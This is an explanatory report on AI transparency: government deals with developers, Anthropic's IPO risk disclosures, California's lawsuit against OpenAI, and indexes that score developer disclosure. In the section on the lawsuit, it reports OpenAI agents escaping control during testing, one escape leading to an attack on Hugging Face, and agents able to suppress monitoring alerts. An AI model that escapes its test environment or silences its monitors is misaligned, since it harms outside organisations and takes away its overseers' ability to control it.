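The administration has preferred to deal directly with developers. In May, after Anthropic's preview of Mythos, officials considered requiring government clearance before some models could be sold. National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* reported that Kevin Hassett, a senior economic adviser to the president, compared the idea to the Food and Drug Administration's reviews of medicines. A federal testing centre was already making voluntary agreements with developers to evaluate their models for national security risks.

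Trump's June executive order provided for early government access to advanced models but left participation voluntary. It is unclear how voluntary this was in practice. That month, the Commerce Department made Anthropic suspend two models, and OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 preview to approved customers at the government's request. A company that knows it may be ordered to suspend a model has good reason to accept such a request. The public finds out what the government learns this way only if the government or the developer announces it.

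On 29 September executives from OpenAI, SpaceX, Meta, Anthropic, Nvidia and Google signed an accord at the White House. According to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, the accord was a "joint commitment" to voluntarily maintain "robust internal controls". That phrase is too vague for outsiders to test, and the accord sets no penalty for breaking the promise. But a public promise can still acquire legal force, because a state can accuse a company of deceiving the public if it tells customers it has robust controls and doesn't have them. This is part of what California has done to OpenAI.

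### What investors must learn

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must describe the material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important. Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if the registration document contained a false statement about something material or left out a fact the company had to include. The company can't use good faith as a defense, which is a major difference from SB 53. If a company sold $20 billion of shares and the price fell by 10% because investors learned of a problem it should have disclosed, the buyers could claim up to $2 billion.

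Companies list nearly everything that could go wrong because so much is at stake. Boston 25 News compared the 93 pages of risk factors in Anthropic's filing with the 38 pages in SpaceX's. Risk factors took up 28% of Anthropic's filing and at most 15% of SpaceX's, which ran to more than 250 pages. Anthropic may face more risks, or its lawyers may be more cautious.

Some of what Anthropic told investors would have little place in a system card:

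- It checks customers' identities more thoroughly in some sales channels than in others, which may limit its ability to keep out malicious users, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.
- Automated safeguards may be out of date, or staff may switch them off by accident. The filters that didn't run on contractors' chats were a similar failure.
- Models that help build their successors could pass on flaws that are "difficult to detect or remediate", as CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quoted.
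- By thezvi's reading, the company's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if this fails.

The last item is probably the most useful. A safety document can describe automated research as a danger that the company is watching, but investors want to know how the company will make money. Someone who reads both the safety document and the filing learns that Anthropic is working hard to automate the research whose risks it assesses. Anthropic was also more candid about the research threshold in the amended filing than in the card for Mythos 5.2.

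Investors' interests are narrower than the public's, though. A risk that would hurt many people without hurting the share price isn't material, however serious it is. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing has little about the risks to everyone else, and wants AI companies to write a second prospectus for the public. thezvi thought that Anthropic downplayed the danger a good deal and wanted to sound as much as possible like a normal company. A prospectus is also a sales document, so executives try to keep the risks their lawyers add from sounding alarming.

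American courts have held that a company can mislead investors when a risk factor describes something as a possibility after it has already happened. Outsiders can therefore ask whether the event behind any "may" or "could" in a filing has already occurred, and the company has a reason to answer truthfully.

### The first year of enforcement

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that its tests were strictly controlled and constantly overseen, but ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. The two claims are for unfair competition and public nuisance, so the state's most prominent case rests mainly on older and broader laws than SB 53. No court has ruled on the allegations. OpenAI replied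 that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major laboratory had identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reported that OpenAI told the Attorney General's office, as part of the investigation, that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint made that number public. Not all of these incidents were necessarily attacks on other organisations. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both named defendants, the total would be only $400,000, although courts can count violations in other ways. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would matter much more than a penalty of that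 size.

The case bears on a common objection to disclosure laws, that regulators can't check what companies tell them. California's Attorney General says that OpenAI hasn't answered detailed questions about the incidents and that their full extent is therefore unknown, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. The state started its investigation only after the attack had become public, and SB 53 gives officials no power to inspect a model or interview staff. The objection is a good one against SB 53, but it supports adding audits and binding requests for information rather than having no law.

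Another objection is that lawyers will make companies say less. The complaint gives this some support, because the state quotes OpenAI's own publications against it, including an October report that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts. In the simple model of costly disclosure, this raises the cost c, so more developers stay silent. But the state also relies on OpenAI's reassurances about safety, and readers would lose little if lawyers removed those, since outsiders could rarely check them. OpenAI published its GPT-6.2 card, which includes a section on omitted obstacles, the day after the state sued. The company must have written most of it before then, so later cards will be better evidence of whether it has become more guarded.

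Critics also expect companies to comply only superficially. A large developer can probably satisfy SB 53 with a few paragraphs stating which risks it assessed and that no model exceeded its thresholds. The biggest companies already published far more than this, so the law has probably changed their system cards little. It should matter more for a company that would otherwise publish nothing, or publish weeks late, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025. The largest developers published more promptly in 2026, when the law was in force, but they were also under much more public scrutiny, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement SB 53 caused.

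## Measuring how transparent developers are

Measuring disclosure the same way every year would make it easier to tell whether laws like SB 53 make developers disclose more. Several groups have tried to do this. Their scores help find gaps, but a high score doesn't mean that outsiders can judge how safe a model is. There is also little evidence on whether the people disclosures are meant to help use them.

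### How the Foundation Model Transparency Index works

The most detailed measure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers from Stanford and other universities have published since 2023. It covers foundation models, which are general-purpose models that people can use or adapt for many tasks. The index has 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, each worth one point. In the 2025 edition, 34 concern what goes into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern what happens after release. For each indicator, Wan and colleagues wrote a definition, notes on what would earn the point and an example of a sufficient answer. One indicator is for disclosing the five largest sources of licensed training data, and only IBM earned that point.

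The researchers contacted 23 companies, and seven agreed to report on their flagship models. For six others, including Anthropic and xAI, the researchers wrote the reports themselves from company websites, model cards, papers and regulatory filings. They also had an AI agent search the same kinds of sources. For the average company, the agent found information the researchers had missed on 13 indicators, and missed information they had found on eight. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that declined to take part and got no score.

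Two researchers independently scored each company on each indicator. They agreed in 89.4% of cases and settled the rest by discussion. The companies then saw their draft scores and could correct or add to their answers. This raised the average score by almost 10 points, from about 31 to 41, and AI21 Labs' score by 19 points.

The final score therefore depends partly on how much work a company puts into the index. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, and the others averaged 25. A comparison by Wan and colleagues suggests that greater openness explains only part of this gap. On six indicators that require something anyone can find, such as a change log or downloadable weights, the first group averaged 4.6 points and the second 3.5, a much smaller relative gap.

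### Scores from 2023 to 2025

| Edition | Companies scored | Who wrote the reports | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | Researchers | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | Companies | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | Companies for seven, researchers for six | 41 | 95 |

IBM scored 95 in 2025, the highest in the index's history. Writer followed with 72, AI21 Labs with 66 and Anthropic with 46. xAI and Midjourney, which makes an image generator, came last with 14 each.

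Companies disclosed least about the properties of their training data, such as its size and languages, earning 15% of the available points on average. They earned 25% for data on how people use their models, 26% for compute and 29% for the models' impact, but 69% for acceptable use policies. Every company published its terms of use, which can help it defend itself in court. Twelve of the 13 published tests of their models' capabilities, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results at release.

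The average transparency score fell by 17 points from 2024 to 2025, but this exaggerates how much transparency declined. Wan and colleagues kept only nine indicators unchanged, wrote 55 new ones, and adapted the other 36 from old ones, often making them stricter. For example, a company could previously earn a point by describing its model's capabilities as broadly as "text generation", but now it has to list the capabilities it specifically trained the model for.

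The set of companies scored also changed. Four newcomers, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, averaged 21.5 points. The average for the nine companies in both editions fell from about 55 points to 49, based on their published scores and score changes. So about two-thirds of the overall drop came from scoring different companies, and the stricter indicators probably explain some of the rest.

Comparing individual answers on indicators that stayed the same is more reliable. AI21 Labs disclosed the size of its training data in 2024 (1.2 trillion tokens) but not in 2025, and OpenAI stopped naming its compute provider. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* states that transparency declined in 2025. That is probably right, but the evidence supports only a modest decline.

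A 2026 edition of the index could help show what the new laws have changed, especially if it kept the 2025 indicators, some of which match the EU's template for describing training data. None seems to have appeared by the autumn. On 13 October, Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) still treated the 2025 edition as the latest and warned readers about the changed criteria. The 2025 edition came out in December, so the next one may not be late, but it may have fewer company reports to draw on. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. If more companies stop reporting, the average score could fall again even if their public documents stay the same.

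### Agents, safety grades and effects after release

Other projects measure things that the index mostly leaves out. The AI Agent Index covers 30 prominent agents, which are products that use a model to carry out tasks such as booking travel or processing invoices. Researchers used public information and correspondence with developers, up to the end of 2025, to fill in 45 fields about each agent. They found no public information for 198 of the 1,350 fields, according to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*.

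Information was missing from 15% of the fields, and the gaps were concentrated in a few areas, including safety. For agents that operate a web browser, 64% of the safety fields lacked information. Only four of the 30 agents had their own system cards, and developers had published no results from internal safety tests for 25 of them. Many developers had documented the underlying model, but an agent can also fail because of the tools, memory and permissions its developer adds.

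The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades safety practices more broadly. The institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026. It used public documents, news reports, benchmark results and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven experts then graded the companies in six areas covering 37 indicators, though not every expert graded every area. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

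Anthropic got a B+ for sharing information but only a D+ for its preparations against existential risks, so a company can evidently tell outsiders a lot and still leave them worried. The information-sharing grade also covers more than disclosure, since one of its ten indicators is whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is a scientific consensus that it is safe. That indicator reflects a company's views but gives outsiders little information about its models.

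Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies, looked at what developers publish about the effects of their models after release. For *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), it reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports from 13 organisations. It rated progress since 2025 on four practices, separately for the leading organisations and the rest. The leaders had made significant progress in sharing how people use their models, and moderate progress in publishing research on social effects, reporting incidents and sharing user feedback. The rest of the field often lagged. (For sharing usage information, the report's summary rates the rest's progress as "limited" in one place and "moderate" in another.)

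Partnership on AI concluded that the public now knows more than ever about how people use AI and how it might affect jobs, but still doesn't know how common harms and serious incidents are. Developers report child sexual abuse material, but nobody outside the companies can say how often people misuse models in most other ways. Partnership on AI also worried that, under new laws and voluntary commitments, developers increasingly give information to officials in private. That could leave the public no better informed, and an index of public documents would miss these disclosures.

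### What a score can't show

Transparency indexes give companies points for disclosing information, without confirming that the information is true. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't independently verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. Wan and colleagues likewise scored companies' answers without auditing the companies. IBM, for example, earned the point for disclosing cost by telling them that its model cost about $10 million to build, including $4 million for processing data.

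A company can also earn a point with an incomplete answer. AI21 Labs reported in 2024 that it had trained a model on 768 Nvidia chips of a particular type and 2,048 Google chips. For its newer model, it gave three types of chip, a total of "about 1,500 processors" and a rough 60:40 split between the two makers. The newer answer is less precise, but the company's score didn't change.

In 2025 a company could get a point for information it didn't have if it said so and named someone who did have it. This is fair, since a developer whose customers run its model on their own computers may not know how they use it. But it makes scores harder to interpret, because a company can score higher than one that reveals more about what people do with AI. Writer got all the points for usage data and Anthropic only 60%. Yet Wan and colleagues call Anthropic a leader in this area because it published findings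 from a million conversations, while Writer told them that it lacked important information about how its customers use its models.

The same can happen with safety information. Suppose an index scores a safety document on ten questions. Nine are about whether the developer lists the risks it considered, names its evaluators, publishes its test results and so on. The tenth is how often the test misses a dangerous model. Developer A answers the first nine and reports that its model passed. Developer B answers only two. It also reports a pass, and adds that the test caught 18 of 20 models that researchers had deliberately made dangerous.

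A scores 9 and B scores 2. But if one model in ten is dangerous, as in the earlier examples, passing a test that catches 90% of dangerous models lowers the chance that B's model is dangerous to about 1%. The 90% estimate comes from only twenty models, but even if the true rate were 70%, the chance would fall to about 3%. The chance that A's model is dangerous could be anywhere between 0% and 10%, depending on the one answer that A left out.

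An index could give some questions more weight than others, but somebody has to choose the weights. The Future of Life Institute lets each expert on its panel decide which indicators matter most. The experts can then reward a developer for an especially important disclosure, but the grades depend on who is on the panel. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the experts disagreed.

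The indices are still useful for finding what is missing, since establishing that a company published nothing about its training data takes much less judgement than deciding whether what it published is good enough. They also seem to make some companies disclose more. In 2024, companies reporting to the Foundation Model Transparency Index each published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. The index can also shape what companies write. In 2025, the researchers gave companies sample answers for the first time, and almost all of IBM's answers followed the samples' format. This makes answers easier to compare, but a company that writes for the index may leave out whatever the index doesn't cover.

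### Whether anyone acts on disclosures

Smith, Chopra and colleagues surveyed 400 people for *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026), asking how well current transparency practices reflect people's needs. Only 28% of ordinary users answered "very well", compared with 53% of people who build AI products and 49% of policymakers. The figure for policymakers is imprecise because only 56 took part, and the researchers recruited most of them through personal contacts. The gap between users and builders is probably real, and it isn't surprising, since technical people write most of the documentation for other technical people. The survey measured satisfaction, not whether respondents had read a system card or changed a decision because of one.

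In 2024 Weixin Liang and colleagues published an analysis of 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face. Developers usually filled in the section on training, but often skipped the ones on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact. In a trial, the researchers then wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. Weekly downloads of these models tended to rise moderately afterwards.

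This suggests that documentation affects which models people choose, but it doesn't show that they choose safer ones. A detailed card may attract users because it explains how to run the model or makes the model look well maintained. The later study of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face fits this interpretation, since it found almost no relation between downloads and safety-related keywords.

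In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil compared policies that make organisations in other industries publish information about risks or performance. They found that disclosure works when the information fits into decisions that people already make and the organisation notices and responds to their choices. For example, restaurants in Los Angeles have to display a hygiene grade. Customers see it at the door, while deciding whether to eat there, and can easily go elsewhere, which gives the owner a reason to clean the kitchen.

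A 200-page system card is of little use in most people's decisions. A person who opens a chatbot to rewrite an email won't read it first, and an employee often can't choose which model the company uses. A large customer that compares several models before signing a contract is better able to use the information. The index scores are consistent with this, since the four companies that Wan and colleagues classify as selling mainly to businesses averaged 68 points, and the other nine averaged 29. Business customers may demand information because they take on some of a model's risks when they build it into their own products. But four companies are a small sample, and one of them, Amazon, scored only 39.

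Third parties can also turn long documents into ratings that buyers can use. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, rates models' documentation with a matrix based on the EU's Code of Practice. A public body choosing a model can then consider its documentation along with its performance. Poor documentation would count against a model, provided that buyers use the rating.

System cards seem to have no equivalent of the trial with 42 models. It is unclear how many people read the cards, whether customers choose differently because of them, or whether developers lose business when a card contains bad news. A few cases suggest that disclosures can have consequences. Anthropic replaced Fable 5's hidden safeguard two days after disclosing it in the card, plausibly because readers had objected, and California quoted OpenAI's publications in its lawsuit. In both cases, the readers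 who mattered were probably specialists, officials or critics rather than ordinary customers.

Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by asking people who buy software for companies or governments to choose between two models, showing some of them the full cards, some a one-page summary and some no safety information. If all three groups chose the less safe model equally often, the cards would not be influencing these buyers, whatever their score in an index. The cards could still be valuable to regulators and researchers, who make different decisions and would need to be studied separately.
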